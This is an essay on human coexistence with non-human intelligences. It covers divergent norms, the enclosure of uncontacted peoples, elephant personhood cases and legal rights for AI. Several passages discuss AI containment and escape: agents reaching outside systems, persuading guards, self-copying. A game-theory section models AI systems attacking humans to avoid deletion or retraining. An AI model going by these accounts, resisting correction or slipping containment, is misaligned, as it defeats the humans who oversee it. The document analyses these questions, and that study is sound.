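# Living with a Non-Human Intelligence That Can Talk to Us: Enclosure, Law, Separate Settlement and Coexistence

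## What sort of intelligence is meant and how its norms could differ

The term non-human intelligence covers any population of non-human agents that can exchange messages with humans about what each side wants and will do. Philosophers, lawyers and scientists have long asked how humans could live with such a population. Most had extraterrestrials or animals in mind, and more recent writers have added artificial intelligence (AI).

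This case differs from ordinary wildlife management because the two sides can communicate, and so can make each other offers and threats. The other population must also be able to make choices, so that what it does next depends partly on what it hears. It also has its own norms, which are rules that members of a group expect one another to follow and enforce through approval, blame or sanction. Two human groups with opposed aims can usually bargain because both have some notion of a promise, an injury and a fair share. A species whose sense of right and wrong has a different history may not share those notions.

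### The four candidates

Animals meet the definition only in part. Whales, dolphins, elephants and apes live in societies and signal to one another in complicated ways. Researchers are trying to decode the clicks of sperm whales, but no one has yet made a proposal to a whale and received a reply.

Asla (2017), in *Xenophilosophy and the Knowledge of Ourselves*, lists what would have to be true before humans could talk to extraterrestrials: life elsewhere, intelligence, compatible technology, a signal that humans recognise as a signal, and a reply that arrives while both civilisations still exist. No one yet has rational grounds to judge whether the first condition is met, let alone the rest.

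Species created by humans, such as animals engineered to reason and speak, exist only in fiction, which has explored them at length. *Meta-Humans and Metanoia* (Kracher, 2006) discusses David Brin's Uplift novels, in which very different life forms must get along to survive.

AI systems can already converse with us. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes the most relevant kind, the language model agent, which is a model trained on text and run inside software that gives it memory, planning and tools. Such agents reason across many fields, recall information over long interactions and pursue complex tasks with some self-direction. One of the paper's examples is Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, which found and exploited serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, almost always without human guidance after the first prompt.

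Philosophers disagree about what such systems are, and most on either side think the answer depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue instead that an AI system with no feelings at all could in principle be a person, by a criterion they take from the political philosopher John Rawls, though they think no current system qualifies. It is also unclear whether today's systems have norms of their own, since companies train them to follow rules the companies chose. Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, describes a common argument that very capable AI would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. He likes the comparison as a way to prompt intuitions but calls it far from airtight, partly because humans would be the ones building the AI.

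### How norms could differ in kind

The classic treatment is Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874). Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect approached the human level. In his account, social instincts first make an animal enjoy the company of its fellows and feel some sympathy for them. Once it can remember its past, it feels pain at recalling times when a brief instinct such as hunger overrode a lasting social one. Language then lets the community express what it wants from each member, and habit strengthens obedience.

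This sequence does not determine what the lasting instincts are for, and Darwin saw that conscience could therefore work the same way in two species but require different conduct. If humans grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and no one would think of interfering. His example is about humans living like bees, but he adds that the bee too would gain some feeling of right and wrong.

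Two of Darwin's contemporaries objected to the example. Frances Power Cobbe, a writer on religion and ethics, complained that it reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin answered that the bee's instincts had arisen for the good of its community, which is what a social duty is supposed to serve. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick made the better objection that a superior bee would surely look for a milder solution to overpopulation. If he was right, a species clever enough to negotiate would probably also have been clever enough to drop its worst customs. Darwin replied that many human societies had responded to the same problem with female infanticide. Reasoning creatures therefore do not always choose the milder solution, though they may still come to prefer it over time.

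A century later the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse extended the question to extraterrestrials in a 1985 essay, *Is rape wrong on Andromeda?* Few prohibitions feel more absolute to humans, yet, as Asla explains Ruse's example, the rule may rest on a contingent fact, such as our being a species with two sexes, rather than on practical reason itself. Ruse (1984), in *Evolution and Morality*, had already argued that cooperation is beneficial, but that working out the benefit of every favour would take time and more brainpower than humans have. Natural selection therefore gave humans a shortcut, the belief that some things are simply right. Had our ancestors lived differently, we could have come to believe that other things were right, and Ruse thinks we might have felt obliged to eat our children.

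*Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (Ruse and Wilson, 1986) traces moral norms to epigenetic rules, which are inherited biases in how the mind develops that make some choices come more easily than others. Its best example is the avoidance of incest between siblings. Children who live in close contact before the age of about six rarely form strong sexual bonds with each other later, even when they are unrelated, as in Israeli kibbutzim where children from different families grew up together. Inbreeding harms offspring, so selection produced the inhibition, and cultures then turned it into a taboo. A species with a different genetic history would have different biases, and Ruse and Wilson suggest that it might regard cannibalism, incest or the killing of parents as highly moral.

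So far this is plausible, but Ruse and Wilson go on to conclude that the ethical code of one species cannot be translated into that of another, which the evidence does not support. The kibbutz children are evidence that one human norm has a biological basis, but not that two species with different biological bases for their norms would share nothing. Ruse and Wilson also evidently understand their imaginary aliens well enough to say what they approve of.

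A species could also have familiar norms but apply them only to its own members. Darwin noticed that the sympathy of social animals extends only to their own group, not to their whole species. The philosopher Joel Kupperman, whose thought experiment Asla retells, imagined an invading species called the Throgs, who come to enjoy flaying randomly chosen humans alive. They listen politely to a delegation of philosophers, but they believe that a duty comes either from a deal between equals or from the conditions of Throg life, and humans can appeal to neither. Kracher thinks that aliens who get a paragraph in a philosophy paper are usually too thinly described to support moral conclusions, because nobody has checked whether such creatures could evolve. Still, the Throgs' indifference doesn't require exotic biology, since humans treat many animals on much the same principle.

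### The case for a shared core

Several writers think there must be a limit to how much norms can differ. Holmes Rolston III, in *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism*, proposes asking aliens whether one should tell the truth, keep promises and be just, and suggests that the Golden Rule may hold as universally as the theory of relativity. The argument is that a society cannot last if its members take help without returning it and break their word whenever it suits them, so any species that has built a society must have rules against both.

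Ruse accepts a good part of this. One of his two sources of cooperation is reciprocal altruism, in which one animal helps another, related or not, and can expect help back. He and Wilson think that human ideas of fairness look much like a product of it. The historian of science Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, goes much further. He agrees that morality evolved, but holds that its judgements bind universally and that we cannot coherently conceive of a species with a fundamentally different system. Darwin's hive looks like a counterexample. Richards could perhaps answer that the bees share our basic principle, the good of the community, and differ only in what serves it. That may be correct, but the bees would still kill their brothers, and an agreement between two species would have to deal with how each one acts, even if they shared a principle.

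The reciprocity argument is strong for dealings inside a society of unrelated individuals who need one another. It weakens in three places:

- Ruse's other source of cooperation is kin selection, in which helping relatives spreads the genes that helper and relatives share. A colony of close relatives might cooperate on that basis alone and have little use for promises.
- Reciprocity depends on a return. Ruse says that people stop feeling obliged towards those who never give anything back, and a much stronger species might come to see humans that way.
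- The argument is about creatures that evolved in societies, and AI systems did not. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar name motives for social cooperation among the ways in which artificial persons would differ from human ones.

It is reasonable to guess that members of most evolved social species would keep promises to each other. Whether they would also keep promises to humans is a separate question.

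### Patients and agents

It is easy to confuse moral patients, beings that others can wrong, with moral agents, beings that others can fairly hold responsible for what they do. A human infant is a patient but not yet an agent, and an AI system without feelings might turn out to be an agent although nothing could hurt it. Asla reports that the philosopher Mark Rowlands adds a third category, the moral subject, for the higher animals. Moral subjects are, roughly, creatures that act from moral motives such as concern for another but that nobody can hold to account.

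The theologian Ted Peters, in *The Inferior ETI Slice*, on the website Counterbalance, observes that humans treat animals by two standards, using them because they are less rational and protecting them because they can suffer. For less intelligent aliens, he would give protection more weight than use, but would not rule out use. Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, reports two tests for deciding whether an alien is a person. The philosopher Roland Puccetti asked whether it can make moral judgements, including ones that humans reject, which is close to a test of agency. The novelist Jean Bruller asked whether it is aware of itself as separate from its surroundings. Freitas found both tests inadequate because observers might never agree that they had seen moral judgement or self-awareness.

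Talk alone is poor evidence of either kind of standing. Carlsmith points out that developers train AI systems to seem human-like, and that the systems may also have incentives to appear more sentient than they are. What such a system says about pain may therefore reflect only its training. Fluent talk about duty is no better as evidence of agency, because a speaker can describe a rule perfectly and be unable to follow it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that the kind of agency they have in mind takes time, since a model that runs for a few minutes could conceivably feel something but could hardly show a stable sense of justice. A lack of intelligible speech doesn't settle the question either. Rowlands imagines a Martian scientist who cannot decipher human speech, sees humans both helping and killing one another, and cannot tell whether they are moral beings. In all these cases, a record of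 conduct would help, especially conduct that required the speaker to give something up.

### Four options and six conditions

Freitas lists many possible relations between two species, including trade, treaty, quarantine, war and indifference. Four of the peaceful possibilities have serious supporters. Enclosure means keeping the other population in a bounded place, or keeping humans out of that place, under rules that humans set. A legal regime gives the other population rights and duties, either under human law or under rules that would apply between any intelligent species. Separate settlement means the other population governs itself in its own territory. Negotiated coexistence means the two populations share a space and some institutions on terms both have accepted.

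Six conditions bear on which of these could work.

- Relative power and its trend. Freitas cites the historian W. H. McNeill, who expected contact to do little harm if humans could accept or refuse it freely, and expected the end of civilisation as we know it if they could not. The trend matters as much as the present balance, because a side that expects to be stronger later has less reason to settle now.
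- Overlap in needed resources. A species that lives in the deep sea competes with humans for fish and quiet water, while AI systems need electricity, chips and land. Most scientists, according to Asla, doubt that a civilisation able to cross interstellar space would have to come looking for resources, though he does not think anyone can exclude it.
- Rate of growth. Even a fast-growing whale population needs years to double, whereas an operator can copy a piece of software in minutes. Fast growth upsets any division of land or votes that depends on numbers.
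- Mutual understanding. Each side needs to know what the other has asked for and what it will treat as a breach. Asla expects that two intelligent species could get there after enough contact, but recognising intelligence does not bring understanding with it.
- Whether representatives can bind members. Freitas imagines antlike creatures with a group mind, none of which is intelligent alone. A promise from such a mind might commit every body it has. Among solitary animals, a promise might commit only the one that made it.
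- The content of the norms. A hive that kills its own drones poses a different problem from one that believes it has a duty to kill its neighbours', and a species can be fair among its own members and still owe outsiders nothing.

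## Enclosure: keeping the two populations apart

Of the four options, enclosure depends least on the other population's norms, because what each side thinks it owes the other matters less when they rarely meet. Enclosure can mean protective isolation, which keeps outsiders away for the good of those inside, or containment, which keeps those inside from getting out for the good of everyone else. Someone can support one and oppose the other without contradiction.

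The best evidence on protective isolation comes from human peoples who live apart from the states around them. They are relevant because governments with far more power than these peoples, and almost no conversation with them, have had to decide whether to leave them alone. The comparison does not imply that they are any less human, and they have the same rights as anyone else.

### North Sentinel Island

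The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel, an island roughly the size of Manhattan in the Bay of Bengal, and have turned away nearly everyone who has tried to land. A 1956 Indian regulation made the lands of the Andaman tribes into reserves and barred outsiders from entering. According to TNPSC Thervupettagam's *Measures for the protection of Sentinelese tribe*, the reserve covers the whole island and five kilometres of sea, and officials circle the island to keep watch as part of an "eyes-on and hands-off" practice.

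The first reason for the rule is disease. Outlook Business' *American Arrested for Trespassing on North Sentinel Island* reports that a British expedition kidnapped several islanders in 1880, and that they fell ill and later died in Port Blair, the colonial capital. The second is violence. The Sentinelese killed two fishermen who drifted ashore in 2006 and an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018. The third is consent. The Sentinelese shoot arrows at visitors, which presumably means they do not consent to visits.

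The zone does not keep everyone out. In March 2025 an American YouTuber, Mykhailo Polyakov, reached the island in an inflatable boat on his third attempt. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?*, he blew a whistle for about an hour, spent five minutes ashore, left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut, and went home with sand samples and a video. A fisherman spotted him on the way back, and police arrested him two days later. He faced up to five years in prison, but Hahn's *Unkontaktierte Völker* reports that a court sentenced him in December to 25 days, which he had already served while awaiting bail. He also paid a fine of 15,000 rupees, about £127, and in May 2026 he put the video on his channel. Polyakov said in his defence that he was vaccinated against flu and measles and never meant to meet anyone face to face. But he could have carried other infections, and a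 fine of that size will not deter people who make their living from views.

### Brazil's no-contact policy

Brazil has a much larger area to protect. Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, counts at least 196 uncontacted groups worldwide, and Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) puts 124 of them in Brazil.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, Brazil's government sought out isolated peoples in order to "pacify" them and open the Amazon, according to Truthout's *Uncontacted Tribes Don't Need the "Protection" of Western Anthropologists*, an opinion piece opposing planned contact. Earlier contacts had already shown the likely harm. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* gives figures for several peoples, including the Nambikwara, who lost 90% of their population between 1948 and 1956. By the late 1980s Funai,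 the federal agency for Indigenous affairs, had switched to the current policy of keeping invaders out of the territory and leaving the people inside alone, except in emergencies.

This boundary restricts only outsiders. The people inside are free to leave, as a group of about 40 Txapanawa did in June 2014, and even the strongest opponents of planned contact do not propose to stop them.

International law requires free, prior and informed consent before anyone undertakes a project on Indigenous land. In *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*, Grattan (2025) quotes the Indigenous rights expert Subhra Bhattacharjee, who says uncontacted groups cannot be asked for consent because getting close enough to ask would put lives at risk. Bhattacharjee concludes that without consent, nobody should enter. Malik (2011), in *No Contact*, is suspicious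 of this reasoning. He calls Brazil's policy the real-life version of the Prime Directive, the rule in *Star Trek* against interfering with less advanced societies, and asks who decides and whether shielding people from modernity is good for them. Leaving these groups free to come out answers part of his objection, but they can hardly make an informed choice about the outside world when they know it mainly through loggers.

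A non-human intelligence that exchanges messages with humans could at least say by radio whether it agreed to enclosure, but it might not understand what it was agreeing to.

Enforcement in Brazil depends on who is in government. President Lula has increased budgets and patrols that his predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro, had cut. Grattan reports that under Bolsonaro an evangelical pastor ran the unit for uncontacted peoples and so had access to their coordinates. The threats reported in 2025 include illegal gold miners, drug traffickers and a planned railway that could affect three uncontacted peoples. Survival says half of the world's uncontacted groups could be gone within ten years if governments and companies do nothing. Daniel Aristizabal, who runs an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he did not have enough information to endorse that claim, though he agreed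 that the situation had reached a tipping point.

### The dispute over planned contact

In *Protecting isolated tribes*, a June editorial in the journal *Science*, the American anthropologists Walker and Hill (2015) argued that leaving isolated peoples alone was failing them. They argued that loggers, miners and smugglers would reach these peoples anyway, so governments should make contact first. Their plan, as summarised in Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, calls for doctors and translators ready to stay for at least a year, enough food, and a reliable way to monitor people's health.

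The evidence on deaths from contact is better than critics allow, but it supports arguments both for and against keeping populations apart. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, which together killed more than 11,000 people. The average epidemic killed people at a rate of 25% of the society per year, but the rate fell over the decades. The paper's statistical model gives 24% for 1963, the average year in the data, and 10% for a hypothetical contact in 2015. All the recorded epidemics after 2000 killed fewer than 5%, though there were only four and two were hepatitis, which seldom kills.

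Losing a tenth of a people would still be a terrible result for a planned policy. Walker and Hill mainly hope to prevent such losses with on-site medical care, which Hill had seen work. After a band of Northern Ache in Paraguay came into contact in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists injected antibiotics and fed the sick, and one person out of 25 died. At Puerto Barra, where a missionary family arrived in 1979 and stayed, none of 35 died. But dozens of Yora in Peru died within weeks when missionaries who had cared for them for up to six months went on leave. Much the same happened at another Ache community in 1975, after a full year of care. A team that met the editorial's one-year minimum and then left could therefore cause a disaster, and Walker and colleagues say that a team may have to stay for decades.

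The other half of their case is that isolation is also deadly. In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) used satellite images to follow the gardens and villages of eight isolated groups over 10 to 14 years. One group was large, with about 400 people, and growing. The other seven had an estimated population of fewer than 120 each and showed no sizable growth. A lone Yanomamö village was abandoned by late 2014, with gold-mining camps nearby, and nobody knew where its people had gone. The paper is more cautious than the editorial, recommending contact only if a population is not growing and a well-organised team is available. Otherwise, it favours watching from a distance or better protection.

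The cleared land visible in satellite images is only a rough guide to the number of people. Groups under pressure sometimes give up gardening and live by hunting, which would look like decline in the images. A population that stays level for a decade also isn't necessarily dying out.

Survival and its allies reject the whole approach. Sydney Possuelo, a former head of Funai, organised contact with the Arara people using doctors, nurses, medicines, a helicopter and experienced staff, and was determined that nobody would die. Truthout quotes him as saying that the diseases came anyway and people died. The same article disputes the claim that populations soon rebound after contact, because it leaves out the peoples who were wiped out. That is also a fair criticism of the epidemic records, since Walker and colleagues say they excluded several missionary contacts with many deaths because the documentation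 was poor.

Others object on political grounds. Feather (2015) argues in *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, that powerful interests would take over any programme of controlled contact, and points out that Peru has opened about a third of the Yora's reserve to gas extraction. He thinks the people themselves should decide. A platform of Indigenous federations in Peru, quoted in Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, called the proposal arrogant and irresponsible.

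Walker and colleagues say that every formerly isolated person they interviewed gave fear of extermination and slavery as the main reason for avoiding contact, and that people want steel tools, trade and new ideas. But Truthout quotes an Awá man from Brazil who would tell his isolated relatives that there is nothing for them outside. All of these people had already left isolation, so their accounts can't establish what those still in the forest would say.

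Both sides want the land secured, and both think that a chance meeting with loggers is the worst kind of contact. They mostly disagree about whether a government is more likely to keep a promise to pay doctors to live in a remote forest for years or a promise to keep loggers out of it for good. Governments have a poor record on both, which favours isolation as the default, because a government can strengthen a weak patrol next year but can't undo an epidemic. The case for sending a prepared team is much stronger when a group has only a few dozen people and miners are already close by, since waiting could kill them.

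Much of this argument depends on germs, and the analogy with another species is weak on that point. If extraterrestrials shared no diseases with humans, the case for isolating them would have to rest on something else, such as the risk that the stronger society would overwhelm the weaker one's way of life. AI systems run on human hardware, so they have no separate territory that humans could stay out of.

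### The case for containment

Suppose humans meet a population that can talk and could do great harm, and whose norms they do not understand. Containing it while still letting it speak would give humans time to learn its language, watch how its members treat one another and see whether it keeps small promises. Containment is also milder than a preventive attack on a rising power. And wrongly confining a population seems easier to correct than wrongly leaving it free, because humans can release a confined population but may never recapture one that has scattered, multiplied or learned to defend itself.

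A little arithmetic shows what this argument depends on. Let *p* be the chance that release today would end in disaster, *L* the size of the loss, and *d* the share of dangerous cases that another year of study would expose. Waiting a year then avoids an expected loss of *d* × *p* × *L*. But it has a cost *c*, which includes the harm to those inside, and it may raise the chance of disaster by some amount *r*, because people with a grievance are more dangerous than people without one. Waiting is worthwhile only if

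*d* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *r* × *L*.

In an invented example, *p* is 5%, study would expose half of the dangerous cases, and confinement adds one percentage point of risk. Waiting then removes 2.5 points of risk and adds one, so it makes sense as long as *c* is less than 1.5% of *L*. If study would expose only a tenth of the dangerous cases, waiting removes half a point and adds a whole one, so it is a mistake even if *c* is zero. Supporters of containment often stress how terrible the disaster would be, but *L* multiplies both the risk removed and the risk added, so a larger *L* doesn't show that confinement lowers the risk. It does make the harm to those inside count for less in the sum, which is a reason to be wary of relying on a large *L*.

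Good conduct under guard is weak evidence of what a population would do once free, because a hostile population with patience would behave as well as a peaceful one in order to get out. Study could still reveal what the population needs, what it can do and how it settles its own quarrels. Keepers could learn more by granting freedom in stages, with real opportunities to cheat at each one, though each stage would leave them less able to reverse the decision. Motives are hard to infer from conduct even without confinement. Walker and Hill think people who avoid strangers do so out of fear, while Survival thinks the same people do so by choice.

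Resentment could last a long time. Fiona Watson of Survival told Grattan that uncontacted peoples avoid outsiders after generations of violence, slavery and disease. If she is right, distrust has outlasted both the original wrongdoers and their victims. This is evidence about humans, though. Another species might not hold grudges, or might hold them only against individuals, and keepers who guessed wrong would not find out until late.

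Enclosures can also leak. A man in a rubber dinghy got through the guarded waters around North Sentinel without help from anyone on the island. A contained population that can talk may persuade one of its guards to help. Cutting off conversation would prevent this but also end most of the learning that justified containment. In 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents under test had reached outside systems from an environment meant to be isolated. One escape by software that can copy itself may end containment, whereas an escape from a population that breeds slowly is a local problem.

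The keeper's own interests also make release less likely, even if it remains possible. In the Amazon, the land is valuable, so those who stand to profit from it push for the enclosure to end. In containment, the value may lie in the work or knowledge of those inside, which gives whoever profits from it a reason never to let them go. Officials who earn nothing from confinement have a similar bias, because someone who orders a release will have to answer for whatever follows, while hardly anyone has to answer for another year of confinement.

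### Sanctuary, quarantine or prison

Governments and companies will naturally choose a kind word for any enclosure they run. Four questions help to show what it really is.

| | Sanctuary | Quarantine | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Those inside | Mainly those outside | Mainly those outside |
| Who consented? | Those inside, or a guardian acting for them | Often nobody inside, but the rule covers anyone exposed | Nobody inside, but they broke a law that applied to everyone |
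| Who reviews it? | The guardian, ideally with an outside check | Health officials and courts | Courts and parole boards |
| What ends it? | The residents leave, or the danger outside passes | The incubation period passes, or a test is clear | The sentence ends |

North Sentinel comes close to a sanctuary. The islanders benefit, the arrows they shoot at visitors are a fair sign that they want to be left alone, and they can end the arrangement themselves. The weak point is outside review of the government's decisions. The Anthropological Survey of India drafted a policy on the Sentinelese, but one of its officials told The Hindu that only the islands' administration can adopt one. The Indian government also plans to build a port, an airport and a city on Great Nicobar, an island in the same archipelago, in the forest of another largely uncontacted people, the Shompen. Mongabay reports that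 39 genocide scholars warned the government in February 2024 that going ahead would amount to genocide. A guardian with plans like these needs an outside check. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights provided one in Ecuador in 2025, when it ruled that the state had failed to protect two isolated peoples in Yasuní National Park.

Containment has no natural end, although its supporters would probably call it a quarantine. A quarantine can end because infections show themselves within a known time, and there is no such period for hostile intentions. A contained population would also be worse off than a convicted prisoner in two respects, because it would have broken no law and would have no release date. Its keepers could partly fix this by stating in advance what evidence would lead to release, and by setting a date after which they must justify each extension to someone who does not benefit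 from the confinement. Lawyers have already asked courts to review the confinement of elephants and apes, which cannot speak for themselves. A non-human intelligence could speak for itself, so whoever reviews its confinement should hear from it.

### When enclosure holds

Protective isolation works best when the border is short and easy to watch, the people inside have what they need, and outsiders have little to gain by entering. It is much easier on a small island than in a forest full of timber and gold. Containment is easiest to justify as a short first stage with a slow-growing population, when the keepers have something specific to find out and don't live off those inside. It becomes unstable if the population grows quickly or needs things from outside. It is also unstable if those inside expect to become strong enough to leave without permission, because their keepers can foresee this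 and have strong reason to tighten the restrictions.

Even the kinder form of enclosure can come under strain when the isolated population grows. In the satellite study by Walker and colleagues, the only clearly thriving group had also increased its raids and thefts over the previous decade. It lives between two contacted Indigenous populations, and both fear it. Isolation had gone well enough for the group to start putting pressure on these neighbours, who had never agreed to serve as its boundary.

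## Human law: giving it rights, duties and the power to trade

Enclosure works by keeping humans and the newcomers apart. If the two are going to meet anyway, humans could instead extend their existing law to the newcomers.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), would tolerate robots with a wide range of values, provided that they and humans shared a law that both found acceptable for settling disputes. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would like to see in the future, most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time were willing to accept very capable robots but thought it essential that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the point. He argues that someone who has to move abroad looks for a country where people will pay for her skills, goods are cheap and her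 life and property are safe, rather than judging it by how its people answer surveys about values. He thinks she should judge immigrants to her own country in much the same way, by whether they are productive and keep the peace.

He allows that newcomers who could vote might repeal the law that protects everyone else, and that very unhappy ones might revolt. He also expects robots to become vastly more capable than humans eventually. Humans would then live like people who have retired to a foreign country, with little to sell but with property that the locals respect. He thinks this could last if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

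Much of this is right, since people buy bread every day from strangers whose values they know nothing about. But Hanson's argument applies only to robots that get what they want mainly by trading. A commenter on the post asked about robots that want to turn everything into paperclips, and added that fair markets have existed only where somebody stopped the powerful from cheating.

The comparison with retirement is also weaker than it looks, because retired people live among neighbours who expect to grow old themselves, whereas no robot expects to become human. In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger guive suggests a different motive for robots to protect human property. If AI systems let someone take it, each would have to wonder whether its own property would be taken next, so all of them would have reason to defend property in general. This argument depends on AI systems doubting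 that the seizures would stop with humans. Slave-owning societies protected the property of free people for centuries while denying slaves any, and the owners did not conclude that their own property was at risk.

### What it means to be a person in law

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights or duties in one's own name. Companies have it almost everywhere, so they can own factories, sign leases and sue suppliers. Some rivers have it too. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament declared the Whanganui River a legal person, with two human guardians to speak for it.

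Lawyers often call this kind of personhood a fiction, because it doesn't depend on the company or the river having a mind. It is a tool that lets a group of people own things together or gives someone standing to act when a river is damaged. A legislature that finds it useless can take it away. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, by contrast, gives every human a right to recognition as a person before the law, and nobody has to show that recognising them is useful.

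A non-human intelligence would not fit neatly into the legal category of either humans or companies. It could make its own decisions without shareholders or guardians, but it could not count on the legal recognition that humans have from birth. Legislators could grant it some rights and not others, as they already do with others. A company can own a mine but cannot vote, and a child has a right to life, though in most American states she can back out of her contracts.

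### The elephant cases

American courts have already had to decide whether an intelligent animal can hold a right in its own name. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a non-profit group, has asked several of them to order elephants moved from zoos to sanctuaries. It relies on habeas corpus, a procedure that lets a prisoner make a jailer justify the detention to a judge.

New York's highest court refused in 2022 to order the release of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. In January 2025 Colorado's highest court voted six to none against releasing five more elephants, Reuters reported. Merrill explains in *Elephants denied ‘personhood’ must sue to leave Colorado zoo* that Colorado's statute lets "any person" apply but does not define the word. The judges held that the legislature meant only humans to use this procedure, even though Colorado law elsewhere counts corporations, estates and governments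 as persons. They said other creatures could not use it, "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be", and that lawmakers would have been explicit if they had wanted such a large change. In a passage quoted in Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren’t Persons*, the court added that every petition by the group that brought the case had failed for the same or very similar reasons.

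A judge in Pittsburgh went a little further in January 2026, when she issued a habeas corpus order for five elephants. The success was limited because the zoo would have to justify the confinement only if its motion to dismiss the case failed, according to WPXI's *Court orders advance animal rights group’s lawsuit against Pittsburgh Zoo*.

The next big decision will come from Hawaiʻi, where the group is acting for Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. An appeals court rejected the petition in January 2026. The majority noted that the common law has traditionally treated "person" and "animal" as separate categories, sud.ua's *Can Elephants Obtain Human Rights* reports. The state's Supreme Court heard arguments on 9 November and was still considering the case in mid-November. Justice Sabrina McKenna worried that petitions for other species could swamp the courts, according to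 Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*, and said the judges would have to set reasonable limits. Justice Todd Eddins brought up the Great Gazoo, an intelligent alien from the cartoon *The Flintstones*. Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă* reports that he asked whether such a being could use habeas corpus if humans held it captive.

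Under the Colorado court's reasoning, an alien who argued its own case in fluent English would also lose, because the judges did not consider what the elephants could understand. This is a poor result for a being that can say what it wants. Judges have some excuse for caution with elephants, because they have to take a human advocate's word for what the animals would choose.

Other courts could still decide differently. Habeas corpus has roots in the common law, which judges make and can change. In the Los Angeles Times article *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026), a former justice of Pakistan's Supreme Court and a Harvard law professor argue that judges have a duty to develop the common law as knowledge grows.

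### State laws against AI personhood

Some American legislatures have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI in advance. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, animals, plants, land, bodies of water and astronomical objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or marrying.

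Laws like these address a real worry. If an AI system were a legal person, the company behind it could blame the system for an accident and leave the victims to sue a defendant with no money. But legislators could prevent that by keeping the company liable as well. A complete ban also rules out the most detailed proposal in this area, which recommends giving AI systems a few limited rights for the sake of human safety.

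### Why owning a capable AI could lead to conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving capable AI systems private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The purpose is to protect humans, so the argument does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer or deserve anything.

They have in mind an AI system with goals that its makers did not intend. It can predict what others will do and plan accordingly. It also has what they call moderate power, meaning it has some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in a fight. Under present law such a system is property. Its owner would have good reason to delete or retrain it, since it would earn no money while pursuing its own goals. If it resisted, the police and the courts would take the owner's side. A system that foresaw this might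 see all of humanity as a threat, not only its owner.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can either ignore the other and pursue its own goals or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. Shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack by humans. The numbers measure how much each side gets of what it wants.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
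|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by not attacking. If the AIs leave humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for the AIs. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

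Only the order of the figures matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker can gain by taking the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, that striking is better than defending, and that war is most destructive when both sides strike. They acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. This is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it also makes the remedy look more necessary. If a surprise attack brought only 2,500, neither side would have reason to attack a peaceful opponent, and peace could hold without new rights.

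If humans and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma, imposing only legal duties on the AI systems would not help. A fine or a court order would not deter a system that already expects its owner to delete it.

### Why protection from harm is fragile

A more modest reform would give AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed without good reason, much as anti-cruelty laws protect animals from the worst treatment. Owners could still make the systems work all day for human purposes. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under this rule the AIs would get 1,500 by obeying and humans would get 3,500 by exploiting them. The AIs would obey because they would get only 1,000 by attacking exploitative humans, and humans would keep exploiting them because they would get only 3,000 by leaving them alone.

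This is peace of a sort. Oddly, though, if humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs would do best by attacking, because they would get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

The arrangement is also fragile. The AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein start with 5,000, the payoff for attacking a passive opponent, which is enough. They then lower it to 3,999. Attack still dominates in the original game, but no division now satisfies both sides, because giving the AIs 1,000 leaves humans with only 2,999. Nobody knows the real payoffs well enough to rely on a safeguard that a change of this size would break.

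The AIs would also have to believe that the protection would last. Humans would give up something with each limit on exploitation, so they would always be tempted to drop these limits, and a shift in the balance of power could strengthen that temptation.

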